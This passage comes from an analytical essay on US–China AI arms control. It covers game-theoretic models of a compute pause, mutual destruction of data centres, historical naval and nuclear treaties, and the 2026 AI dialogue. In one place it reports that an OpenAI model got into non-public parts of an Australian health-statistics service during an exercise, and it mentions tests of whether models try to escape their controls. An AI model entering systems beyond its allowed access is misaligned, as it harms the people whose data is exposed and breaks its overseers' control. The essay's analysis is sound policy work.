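Monitoring does not have to be very good to pass this test. With a window of 12 months, *m* = 0.0319 is enough, which gives inspectors a 32 per cent chance of uncovering a breakout in time. A country that cheated would have a 32 per cent chance of 1.0 and a 68 per cent chance of 3.2, which averages 2.5, the same as cooperating. Even when the condition holds, the pause is only one possible outcome, because a country that expects the other to race will still race.

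### How the response window shrinks

The main example has a follower whose models are six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead. At first it gets 81 per cent of its progress by copying the leader's methods and ideas, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, and the follower has to close the rest with its own, much slower research.

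Compute doubles every six months during the pause. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A breakout that starts later can use more chips, although the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

| Month in which the breakout starts | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
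|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of inspections good enough to deter cheating outweighs what each country gains by not racing, so each would do better to leave the agreement. The AI Futures Project wants the pause in Plan A to last five years, from 2035 to 2040.

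This differs from the shifts in power behind Powell's commitment problem because nothing visible has changed. A government that tracked only the quality of the other side's models would see the same six-month lead in the second year as in the first and think itself just as safe.

### Rivals of equal strength

Gan then makes the two countries more alike. A follower with more compute of its own depends less on copying, so its progress slows less as it nears the leader.

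| The leader's rival | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of its progress from copying | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 61% from copying | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Six months behind, 41% from copying | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, equal compute, no copying | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal in models and compute; a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
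| Equal in models and compute; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal in models and compute; an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

The follower with equal compute most closely matches what parity in chips would produce at first, since the best Chinese models are four to nine months behind. With a window of 4.4 months, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that. If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest workable window would be 3.45 months, so the pause could begin. By the paper's formula, the pause would then last about five months. A real follower would also keep copying, which would shorten the window further.

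If two countries are equal in both models and compute, a country that cheats has no gap to close and takes the lead on the first day of its breakout. A pause can therefore hold only if a small lead does no harm. The pause lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive advantage requires a 12-month lead, but it never starts if a six-month lead is enough.

Equality does help in another respect, because a pause lasts longer when neither country expects to gain more control than the other in an open race. The main example assumes that each would end up with half the strategic control. If the leader expected 55 per cent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from a breakout, and the pause would last only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent it would last until month 2.9. Japan's exit from the naval treaty fits this pattern.

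Equal stakes therefore make the agreement more stable, but equal strength makes it more fragile. In reality, stakes and strength are linked, because a country that is far ahead should expect to do better in a race. Gan notes that the two effects would work against each other but models them separately. A large American lead would allow more time to respond but also give China more reason to cheat, so the paper does not show that an unequal agreement would last longer overall.

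### The assumptions behind the dates

All these dates come from illustrative inputs. The values of survival and control and the cost of monitoring were assumed without evidence. The paper supports the claim that the window shrinks while compute grows, but its results can't be used to estimate how many months an actual agreement would have.

The most important assumption is about what makes a breakout decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader after a year. But even if the leader waits out the whole 36-month pause, it reaches the model's finishing line, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, before the follower does. If only the finish matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The shrinking window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, as it would be if a country could use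 a better model to break into the other's computer systems.

Monitoring costs matter almost as much. Halving them would make the pause in the main example worth keeping through month 31.8, and doubling them would prevent it from starting. If a government took two months to restart its programme after a discovery, the pause would end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. The same would happen if compute doubled every three months instead of six.

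The model's standard for inspections is also low. It treats a breakout as deterred even if it would succeed 68 per cent of the time, because the average payoff from trying is no better than from cooperating. A real government would probably want more protection. To cut the chance of success to 10 per cent with a 12-month window, the two countries would need about 0.19 findings a month. That would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, while the whole gain from cooperating is only 1.5.

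A higher risk of catastrophe can make the agreement harder to enforce. The paper's payoffs assume a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race, but its simulation of AI development gives 80 per cent. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. The agreement then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

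Governments could make the pause last longer if both sides did the same safety research and let each other check it. Cooperating would then be worth more, and the pause in the example would last until month 25.5.

Growth in compute shortens the window, so they could also stop that growth. The paper does not work through a ceiling on chips, but its equations allow it. With compute frozen, a follower with equal chips and a six-month lag would need about 5.1 months to catch up, now or at any later date. That is too short at the original price of monitoring but long enough at half that price, and it would stay long enough for as long as the ceiling held. For two full equals, the progress that makes up a 12-month lead would take about 17 months on frozen chips, which is long enough even at the original price.

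An equal ceiling that both countries have already reached would therefore suit them much better than a pause that lets them keep adding chips. Better training methods would start to shorten the window again, so the agreement would also need some limit on research.

### The danger of accumulated compute

More compute makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous as well as more likely. Forethought compares the compute that Plan A lets the world build to dry tinder stacked inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates. The fire is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress keeps accelerating.

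The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Under Plan A, compute grows 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore run about 25 times as fast as it would have without a deal, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times as fast. A year of progress at the no-deal pace would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

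The estimate depends on how much extra chips speed up research. If research speed rose only with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, progress would be ten times as fast in 2033 and a year's worth would take about five weeks. A commenter on Forethought's post adds that more chips can't shorten some steps. For example, an experiment may need a week to show a result. If a tenth of the year's work were like that, the explosion would take at least about five weeks.

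Five weeks is still very little time for two governments to notice what is happening and agree on a response. Forethought also expects more companies and countries to have enough compute for an explosion as the 2030s go on. A government would be tempted to start first if it feared that one of them would start in secret. How much this should count against Plan A depends on how dangerous the alternative, an ordinary race, would be. If that race were almost certain to end in disaster, a faster one would add little harm. If the risk of disaster were about 10 per cent, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the accumulated compute could make things much worse.

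### The power to destroy each other's data centres

Plan A's remedy is to let each government keep the power to destroy the other's new data centres, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi points out that this is a version of an earlier idea, mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate AI alone.

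Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described two ways to do it in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026. Engineers could design new chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China could build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff would probably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo thinks this would be much less likely to start a world war than missiles aimed at Virginia. He would use both methods, because some people distrust the technical one and others think no American government would build in Mongolia. If Mongolia or Canada refused, he expects other countries would accept in return for money and some influence over AI.

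Forethought questions whether a government would notice a violation quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion takes days, a delay of a few days could be fatal, and a country that expected to lose its data centres could first copy its best models to a safe place. Kokotajlo answers that companies would publish logs of their research in real time. Rival companies would read them and have every reason to complain about violations, whereas a monthly auditor would leave a month between visits for cheating.

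Kokotajlo is less worried about hidden projects, because a small stock of smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. The AI Futures Project worked through a case in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric dam. If a site like that could reach superintelligence in two years, he argues, today's largest companies could do so in a few months, and the world would be in great danger without a deal.

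The harder problem is whether a government would carry out the destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Here the country enforcing the agreement is the attacker, so fear of retaliation discourages enforcement. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. In Gan's example, the compliant country gets 1.0 by racing, so it would choose destruction only if it valued what was left afterwards at more than 1.0.

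To prevent a quick recovery, each side would have to destroy the other's chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, as well as its data centres. By then, the factories and robots might be most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems decide when to attack, without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but governments that have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would probably be reluctant to agree.

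Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous, and wants it to be. He thinks a government should destroy the other's compute only to stop something worse, and should handle smaller disputes through tariffs and ordinary pressure. He told 80,000 Hours that the threat might fail if a new American president favours AI, safety research has made real progress, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments might have doubts but not want to wreck their economies over them, so the United States would go ahead. Kokotajlo accepts that this could end badly, and says the project's main concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He still prefers this outcome to the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem.

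That reply works if governments' fears rise and fall with the actual danger. It is weaker against the worry about timing, because a government that took several days to become frightened enough to act might be too late.

A critic of Plan A, in the exchange with the AI Futures Project, says the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one scene, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a way for models to learn on the job. American regulators think this is unsafe, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents threaten each other until they settle. The critic thinks few governments would sign a deal that put much of their economy at a rival's mercy without rules for such cases. The project replied that it had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thought even this loose arrangement would be better than no deal. The naval treaty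 also had little procedure, but it required a conference if new technology upset the balance.

The critic also doubts that the signal would be clear enough. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous advance in AI would have to be judged by a panel of experts, who often disagree. A government might also destroy the other's compute for reasons other than a dangerous advance. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China could gain by wiping out both countries' chips. The heavy loss in Kokotajlo's proposal would not prevent that, because it deters both sides equally only if both have about as much to lose.

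Kokotajlo thinks Forethought's alternative, banning new chips while letting software improve slowly, is reasonable. If the deal collapsed, the two countries would first have to build the chips, which takes time. His main reservation is that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also expects new methods to be riskier than larger versions of familiar models, and thinks extra compute could allow safer designs that are a tenth as efficient. The ban is still clearly attractive for parity, because it keeps the response window from shrinking and leaves less to destroy.

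### Warning time at sea

Each battleship took about three years to build, which gave rivals plenty of warning. A secret one would have added one-fifteenth to a fleet of fifteen, and a rival that found out a year late could have matched it about a year late. The rival would have been one ship short only briefly, and the extra ship would not have helped its owner build the next one faster. A more capable AI model does help its owner build the next one, so a rival that responds late may never catch up.

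The treaty's notice period gave the other powers more warning. Japan gave notice in December 1934 but was not free to build beyond the limits until the start of 1937, so its first battleship to exceed them could not legally have joined the fleet until around 1940, more than five years after the notice.

The United States did not use that time well. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, describe how Franklin Roosevelt's government held back its own shipbuilding after Japan left the London naval conference of 1936, hoping to draw Japan back to the talks. It ordered a massive fleet only in the late 1930s, and Japan attacked in 1941, while it still had its head start.

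Their account also shows why Japan stopped cooperating. In 1921 Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, head of the Japanese navy, thought that Japan was "simply not up to" a race with the United States. His successors accepted that American industry was far stronger but doubted that American politicians would pay to use it. The Depression and the isolationism that followed seemed to prove them right. The naval treaty, like the pause in Gan's model, depended on a believable threat to restart the race, and it broke down once Japan stopped believing it.

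An AI agreement would leave much less time to respond to a breakout than a naval treaty did. According to Finke, developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site, which uses as much power as a large city, takes 12 months. Unlike a navy that wanted another battleship, a company might not need to build anything to break out. It could move chips from serving customers to a forbidden training run.

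### Third powers

The ceiling on British and American battleships would have been much less useful without Japan. Japan, France and Italy were together allowed 665,000 tons, more than either Britain or the United States. If those three countries had stayed outside the agreement and kept building, Britain and the United States could not have kept to their own limits for long.

Including other powers made the Washington Naval Treaty possible but also gave each of them the power to end it. Japan's leaders wanted to save money, as did Britain and the United States, which had come to negotiate for that reason. Maurer and Maurer report that the prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, welcomed a treaty that let Japan spend less on arms. The three countries agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships. By the mid-1930s Japanese politics had changed, and Japan's notice ended the treaty for everyone, although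 Britain and the United States were still content with parity.

A two-country treaty has a different weakness, because the parties may have to respond to a country that never signed. In 2002 the United States withdrew from its 1972 missile-defence treaty with the Soviet Union. George W. Bush said he was withdrawing because the treaty stopped his government from defending the country against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". Equality with Russia did not keep the United States in the treaty, because the threats he cited came from others.

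Finke thinks something similar could happen with AI. A country outside the agreement that had been well behind could get enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begin to build the data centre. The members would need to be free of the limit before the data centre was finished. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, which is how long the fastest construction so far has taken. That is short, but about 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in one study had notice periods of four months or less. A two-year notice period, like the naval treaty's, would bind both countries long after the newcomer had caught up. If no outsider could reach the frontier, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

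A fixed ceiling on American and Chinese compute would make this problem urgent. Other countries now have about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute, or some 7 million H100-equivalents. If their combined stock kept doubling every seven months while the United States and China stood still, it would match the present American stock in about 14 months. No single one of these countries would be close to that, but a few could pool their chips.

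A third country at the frontier would also complicate Plan A's system of mutual destruction. Forethought asks where Europe would put its data centres. Those within China's reach would probably be out of America's, so the United States would have to trust its main rival to destroy them if Europe cheated. China and Europe could also cheat together, and the United States could not stop them. Kokotajlo expects long arguments about who could destroy whose compute and says a deal could plausibly fail over them.

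The United States and China have one advantage over the powers of 1922. Japan could build battleships in its own yards, but almost every country that wants frontier AI has to buy chips from a few suppliers. If the two governments and Taiwan agreed to refuse those sales, they could keep other countries below the ceiling for several years. The AI Futures Project instead wants leading companies in as many as six countries by 2035. That would prevent two governments from controlling the technology between them, but six countries at the frontier would form 15 pairs of rivals, each with its own response window.

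## Shared values and political trust

When Britain and the United States agreed on naval parity in 1922, they had a common language, similar laws and elected governments. If those similarities kept the peace between them, the treaty deserves less credit for it, and an agreement between the United States and China would lack the main cause of that peace.

### Likeness and the Anglo-American peace

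In *Safe Passage* (2017), the American defence scholar Kori Schake argues that British governments found American gains easier to accept because the two countries grew more alike as the balance of power shifted. The United States replaced Britain as the world's leading power in what Schake considers the only peaceful change of that kind in modern history. She follows nine episodes between the Monroe Doctrine of 1823 and the Second World War. Britain gave the vote to most men, and the United States, after conquering the American West, took colonies of its own. Each came to see the other as similar to itself and different from everyone else. Schake doubts that the same would happen with China.

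One of the nine episodes is the 1895 dispute over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. President Grover Cleveland demanded arbitration and hinted at war if Britain refused. Britain had by far the stronger navy, but it agreed to arbitrate. The likeness between the two countries can explain that restraint, since many Britons thought of Americans as kin and did not want to fight them.

The political scientist Christopher Layne's *Kant or Cant* (1994) attributes Britain's decision to settle the same crisis to its conflicts with other powers. In January 1896 the German emperor publicly congratulated the Boer president, Paul Kruger, by telegram on defeating a British-led raid. Britain was also at odds with France and Russia, and could not spare the ships for a war in the Americas. Within days of the telegram, the British cabinet decided to settle with Washington.

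Charles Kupchan combines the two explanations in *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010). He argues that Britain first gave way because it had too many rivals, that the United States answered with restraint, and that the talk of kinship came afterwards. The United States and China have little likeness to build on, but if a sense of kinship can follow from a series of concessions that both sides honour, they could start with small ones.

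All three explanations concern events that were over by 1922. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, and the two countries then went through half a century of shifting power without a war or an arms agreement. They also fought on the same side in 1917 and 1918.

The dispute over cruisers gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the treaty, because the treaty did not limit cruiser numbers. Relations between Britain and the United States became quite bad after the cruiser talks failed in 1927. Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, told the cabinet that everyone knew war with the United States was not unthinkable. Congress authorised fifteen more heavy cruisers in 1929, and in 1930 the American army had an approved plan for fighting the British Empire. But neither government came close to using force, and they settled the dispute in London that year.

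It is fair to say that the treaty ended the battleship race. Without it, Britain would have had to take on more debt or openly accept second place, and the quarrel would probably have been worse than the one over cruisers. Premise 1 still holds in a modest form, which is that the treaty made an already peaceful change cheaper and less bitter.

### Japan under the same treaty

Japan had no comparable sense of likeness when it signed the treaty. At the Paris peace conference in 1919 it had failed to get racial equality written into the rules of the League of Nations, and in 1924 Congress barred nearly all Japanese immigration. Japan still kept most of its naval promises. It sank the unfinished battleship *Tosa* after using it for target practice, and turned two other hulls into aircraft carriers. Several of its heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, but so did some of Italy's. It did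 not lay down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, until November 1937, ten months after the treaty had ended.

Support for the limits broke down inside Japan. At the 1930 London conference, the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and full parity in submarines. The naval staff objected that he had overruled it on a matter of defence. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi that November, and he died the next year. In May 1932 naval officers killed another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. The officers who had supported the treaties lost their posts, and few people were left to oppose a navy that wanted to withdraw from the treaties.

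At the London talks of 1934, Japan asked for parity with Britain and the United States, proposing a common upper limit for the largest navies. The Americans and British refused, partly because a Japanese fleet of equal size, concentrated in one ocean, would have dominated the western Pacific. In December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty.

Similarity between countries may have influenced which one was offered parity, although industrial strength is the simpler explanation, since the United States could outbuild Britain and Japan could outbuild neither. Japan's exit is also hard to interpret. Japan felt less kinship with the Americans than Britain did and had a smaller share of the tonnage, and either difference could have caused the resentment of the 1930s. Separating the two explanations requires a case in which ideological enemies agreed on equal shares.

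### The Soviet Union and nuclear parity

The United States had a large lead over the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade closing the gap. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. One limited each country to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors apiece. The other, an interim agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. It left the Soviet Union with more launchers on land, 1,618 to 1,054, while the United States had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

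The Senate objected to the unequal launcher figures and asked that any later treaty not leave the United States with the lower limits. At Vladivostok in 1974, the two governments agreed on a limit of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side. They included that limit in a 1979 treaty, which also required a later cut to 2,250. The Senate never approved the treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after it was signed, but both governments said they would observe its limits and broadly did so until 1986.

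The two leaders did not pretend to share values. In 1972 they signed a statement of principles under which differences in ideology were no obstacle to normal relations based on equality. Soviet leaders prized the word "equality" because they wanted the United States to treat them as an equal power. They saw formal parity partly as a reward for having caught up.

Soviet conduct under these agreements was mixed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the missile-defence treaty. American satellites spotted it, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation. Its secret biological weapons programme, which satellites could not see, continued throughout. The Soviet government's values were the same in both cases, but it kept its promises much better where the United States could check them.

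The agreements explain little of the absence of war, since each side could have destroyed the other with or without them. They also did not stop the competition, and the Americans and Soviets added thousands of warheads during the 1970s because the first agreement limited launchers but not warheads. But the agreements do show that bitter opponents can agree to equality in writing and largely keep to it for years.

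| | Britain and the United States | Japan and the United States | The Soviet Union and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of likeness | Strong | Weak | Almost none |
| Agreed shares | Equal | Three to five | Unequal in 1972, equal from 1974 |
| Did they sign? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the Senate did not approve the 1979 treaty |
| Did they comply? | Yes | Mostly, until the treaty ended | Mostly, where satellites could check |
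| Did the weaker side accept its place? | Yes, when the US Navy passed Britain's in the 1940s | No | Yes, in the late 1980s |

The last row fits Schake's argument fairly well. Britain relied on American help in the Second World War and regarded the larger American fleet as protection. The Soviet Union fell behind under Mikhail Gorbachev, who by then was adopting many Western political ideas, although its nuclear arsenal also let it fall behind without fearing invasion. Japan had neither political trust in its rivals nor a nuclear arsenal to protect it.

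### What likeness would change in AI

Shared values do not seem necessary for signing an agreement or for keeping one that both sides can verify. They matter more for how much a country minds coming second, which affects whether it will risk parity and accept the result if its rival pulls ahead.

The earlier example of a leader choosing between racing and an equal ceiling can include this. There, the leader cared only about its own gains and would concede if it expected racing to leave it with less than 60 of the 100 points in the second period. Now suppose that it also values each point its rival gets at *v* of its own. A friend's gains are worth something to it, so *v* is positive, while an enemy's gains do harm, so *v* is negative. Racing gives the follower 100 − *S*, where *S* is the leader's expected share, and the ceiling gives the follower 80. The leader prefers the ceiling if:

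120 + 80*v* > 60 + *S* + *v*(100 − *S*)

which is the same as *S* < (60 − 20*v*)/(1 − *v*), for any *v* below 1.

| Value to the leader of each point its rival gains | The leader concedes if it expects a share below |
|---|---|
| +0.25 | 73 |
| 0 | 60 |
| −0.25 | 52 |
| −0.5 | 47 |

An American government that expected to keep 80 per cent would concede parity only if *v*, the value it places on China's gains relative to its own, were at least a third. Anthropic's fear that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI for repression implies that *v* is well below zero. The same reasoning applies in Beijing, where officials may expect an American lead to bring pressure for a change of government.

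Values determine how bad it would be to lose, while political trust is a judgement about how likely the other side is to cheat. The Americans trusted the Soviet Union very little, so they negotiated limits that satellites could check. A country needs less trust if it has better evidence of compliance.

### US–China talks from 2024 to September 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over nuclear decisions.

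Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan on 30 October 2025, mainly to agree a truce over tariffs and rare earths. China's account of the meeting merely listed AI among the fields where the two countries could cooperate. In Beijing in May 2026 they went further and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that visit describes the aim for the whole relationship as "strategic stability", a term from Cold War nuclear diplomacy.

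By July, officials were preparing for talks in September, which would be the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) quotes the view in Chinese state media that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing, after China had signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

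The first exchange took place in September during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A trade negotiation is an odd place to discuss catastrophic risk. It puts the subject in front of officials who already meet regularly, but it also makes it easy for either side to treat safety as something to exchange for concessions on tariffs or chips.

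Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. On the morning of the main talks, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The two governments still announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they promised faster work on military crisis communications.

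The two governments did not agree on what to call the subject. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions, which also differ on timing. The Americans expected the next exchange by November, and the Chinese expected it in November. The difference in timing is trivial, but the powers that signed the 1922 naval treaty agreed on a single text that defined a capital ship.

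### The exchange due in November

Treasury Secretary Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November. He wanted the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them, and hoped the talks would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

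China's agenda was more about rules. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, had described it in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing people close to the Chinese negotiators. It said there had been too little time in September for specifics, so the November round would take them up. The two sides would first define a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it didn't. China also wanted more countries to have a say. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could act first if the federal government was slow.

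It is unclear whether this exchange took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date a week after Bessent's speech. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the talks as due that month. Officials may have counted as the exchange the presidents' 19 November meeting in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue.

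That meeting produced two spoken statements. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. This commitment would extend the Lima principle well beyond nuclear weapons.

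The scope of Trump and Xi's agreement to involve humans in military AI decisions is uncertain, and a treaty would have to define it. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first applied the rule to "any military decisions" and later only to launching a "major military operation". The first wording would require a person to approve each shot by a missile-defence system that fires automatically at incoming rockets, while the second probably would not.

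Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the summit. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. Bessent said the H200, a chip one tier below Nvidia's best, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had placed few orders. So while the two countries were discussing safety, the American government was working to widen the gap that an equal ceiling would close. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

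### Testing the incident channel

The incident channel is the most practical result of the year's diplomacy, and it has a Cold War model. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and both governments understood what a detonation was.

AI has no such obvious threshold. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service during an internal exercise, and the company found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. It is hard to say whether Washington should have told Beijing. The model was American, the system belonged to a third country, and the damage seems to have been slight. If the model had got into a Chinese hospital or power company instead, Beijing might have taken it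 for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted by EconoTimes, warns of such a misreading and notes that the United States and China lack common criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond.

The channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. The two militaries had a telephone link, but China treated refusing to talk as a way to show displeasure. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to. Using the link regularly for minor events would help, because answering would then no longer look like a concession.

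Past agreements give American negotiators reason to doubt that China would keep a new one, and Chinese negotiators reason to doubt that the next American president would. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Chinese intrusions fell for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing Beijing of violating the agreement. That year Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran, which China had also signed.

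### Proposals for the dialogue

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but expects distrust to hinder even these, EconoTimes reports. The two governments could, for instance, compare how they test whether a model tries to escape its controls, without revealing how they trained it. Such exchanges are easy to begin because each country can try the other's tests itself and doesn't need to believe the other's account of its own models.

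Some tests of AI models are riskier to share than others. A good test of whether a model can design a pathogen comes close to a guide to designing one, and a test of hacking skill shows the other side which weaknesses the testers know about. Tests of whether a model obeys instructions to stop are safer to share, and they bear on the danger both governments say they worry about, which is losing control of AI.

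The Carnegie Endowment's approach is "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer without having to rely on the other's promises. This suits a relationship with little trust, and it would survive a breakdown in the talks. Parallel work can remove carelessness, but it does little to stop companies from rushing, which is the problem codified parity is supposed to solve. A company that spends three extra months on testing still loses three months to its rivals, and a parallel effort gives its government no assurance that the other side's companies are waiting too.

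The Center for American Progress goes further and wants the two governments to explore pacing, meaning an agreed limit on how fast companies develop frontier models. Pacing would address haste, and it comes closest to an agreed parity. It also requires the most trust, because each government would give up real advances while relying on the other's word or on inspections that do not exist yet. The Center proposes only exploring the idea, which is a realistic goal for a twice-yearly meeting.

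Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, proposes a middle course in Caixin, with the next subject being what developers must do before they release a system. A common list of duties would apply equally to both countries whoever was ahead, much as an equal prohibition would. The follower would lose little by accepting it, and the leader could keep its lead. It would also give the two governments practice in checking compliance before they tried to do so with limits on compute.

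Under Kupchan's sequence, these proposals could build on one another, with shared tests leading to common duties, and common duties to limits. The Soviet case offers some support, since the hotline of 1963 and the notification agreement of 1971 came before the limits of 1972. But the Americans accepted those limits because the Soviet Union had caught up, which was not a result of eight years of friendlier contact. Talks can make an agreement easier to write once both governments want one.

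### Shared fears and conflicting aims

Both governments fear that AI will do damage neither intended, for example if a model escapes its developer's control, a criminal group uses one to attack hospitals or a general mistakes an accident for an attack. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said after the September summit that the presidents had agreed to work together against the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Bessent speaks of shared risks too. The nuclear powers were in a similar position after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them both, but the AI incidents so far have been much milder, and Trump has repeatedly played down the danger.

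The two governments want different things from the talks, and what each asks for first is nearly the last thing the other would concede. The United States would like warnings and common testing practices while it keeps its lead and its chip controls, and it wants Chinese companies to stop copying American models. China wants definitions, duties with consequences for breaching them, a larger role for other countries and, above all, access to technology.

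Fear of unsafe AI can also push the United States and China apart. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. On that view, every sign that Chinese AI is unsafe is a reason for the United States to go faster. Chinese officials can make the same argument about American models, which were involved in several of the worst incidents of 2026.

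## What each side could verify

Governments that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if each can see what the other is doing. That took little effort under the 1922 naval treaty, which worked without inspectors. An AI agreement would need much more checking, but how much more depends on what the two sides decide to make equal.

### How the powers watched each other's navies

A battleship was enormous and spent much of its long construction on an open slipway. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites a 1932 memorandum in which the British Admiralty saw no need to inspect the number of ships or the size of their guns, since nobody could seriously doubt the facts. French delegates had argued at the Washington conference that a country could hardly lay a keel without the world hearing of it. The Admiralty accepted that spies would miss a small excess in tonnage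 but expected them to notice a large one.

Most of the monitoring was routine. Parliaments approved money for warships in public, and newspapers reported on their construction. American naval attachés in Tokyo relied heavily on the press and on the Japanese navy's own journals, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security website.

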